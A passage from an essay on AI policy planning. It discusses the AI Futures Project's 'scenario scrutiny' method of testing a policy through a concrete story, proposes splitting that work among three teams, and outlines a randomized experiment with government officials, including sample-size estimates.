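### Testing a policy inside a story

The AI Futures Project proposes a different remedy, called "scenario scrutiny". Supporters of an AI policy have to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own best interests. If they can't write such a story, the policy is probably flawed.

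The examples are persuasive. Retraining displaced office workers has helped after earlier waves of automation, but it is not clear what they should train for in a story where AI can do all office work and is rapidly learning to do manual work. "Beat China to AGI" looks less like a strategy once somebody has to write what happens after the victory, when China launches an emergency programme and catches up a year later. A law that makes developers liable for harm might prevent some reckless releases, but it offers OpenBrain's managers little help when they have to decide about Agent-4.

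The AI Futures Project also found a gap in its own plans this way. Its next large project is a story about what the American government should do, published with a set of recommendations. In the story, the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI becomes better than any human programmer. While writing it, the team noticed that neither country would be able to check whether the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. They added a crash programme to develop it and changed their present priorities to match. This is backcasting in the form of a story, and it improved the plan before anyone had started to carry it out.

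Scenario scrutiny is therefore some evidence against separating scenarios from pathways. The authors noticed the missing technology because they had to work out in detail how the policy would operate in the world they described. A list of policy-free scenarios might not have revealed it. A pathway with dated steps could have, but only if somebody had asked how each country would check on the other.

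The method also has a weakness that separation would help correct. The same person writes both the policy and the world in which it has to succeed. Someone who favours inspections can write a story in which developers cooperate, allies join in and dangerous models are easy to recognise. The AI Futures Project acknowledges part of this problem, saying that a good story is not enough to justify a policy. It also warns that writers may become too attached to one scenario, and may feel more confident about a plan while still confused about parts of it.

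Asking whether everyone is following their own interests makes it harder to write a convenient story. The question works less well for leaders who act on pride or impulse. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always act in their own interest, but wants writers to state the reason when someone doesn't.

Governments could keep most of the benefit by dividing the work among three teams. One would write the background without knowing which policy is under test. A second would add the policy and describe what it changes. A third would play the companies and foreign governments that might want to get around the policy. This last part is practical, because the AI Futures Project already runs tabletop exercises in which each player pursues a different actor's aims. Officials would then have separate descriptions of the world and the policy, in line with the fifth premise. They would also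 have a concrete story that combines the two, which would address RAND's objection.

### An experiment with officials

Researchers could test whether this division of labour is worth the extra staff. They could invite officials to spend a day on a simulated AI policy problem with a fixed budget, a target and a list of possible measures. They would randomly assign each official to one of three groups and give all three the same facts.

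| Group | How the material is presented | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Stories in which government measures and outside events form one plot | Everyday language |
| Separate | Scenarios without the measures, then a dated plan to test in each one | "Scenario" and "pathway" with fixed meanings |
| Separate, loose wording | The same as the second group | The two words used interchangeably, as the IPCC does |

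Each official would choose a package of measures in the morning, receive unexpected news at midday and then have a chance to revise the package. The researchers would run every package through 1,000 simulated futures, including kinds that none of the materials described. Phadnis and colleagues note that one cannot judge a planning method by how a single real decision turns out, because so much else affects the result. Using many simulated futures avoids this problem. A package might count as sound if it met the target in at least 80 percent of them.

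Suppose half the officials in the mixed group chose a sound package and 70 percent in the second group did. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the researchers would need about 93 officials in each group, or 279 across the three groups. If only 60 percent of the second group did, each group would need nearly 400.

The simulation would have to be fair to all three groups. If the same people wrote the materials and the simulation's rules, they could easily reward the kind of plan they expected the second group to make. A separate team should therefore write the rules, and the researchers should publish their scoring method before the first session. Even then, officials in a simulation don't have to deal with lobbyists, newspapers or a finance ministry, so a good result would show only that separation helps people think, not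 that officials could maintain it in a real department.

If the second group did no better than the first, governments would have little reason to pay for separate scenarios and plans. If the second and third groups did equally well and both beat the first, separation would be useful but the vocabulary wouldn't matter. GO-Science already runs workshops to help departments use its scenarios, so it could start by randomly assigning departments different versions of the material.
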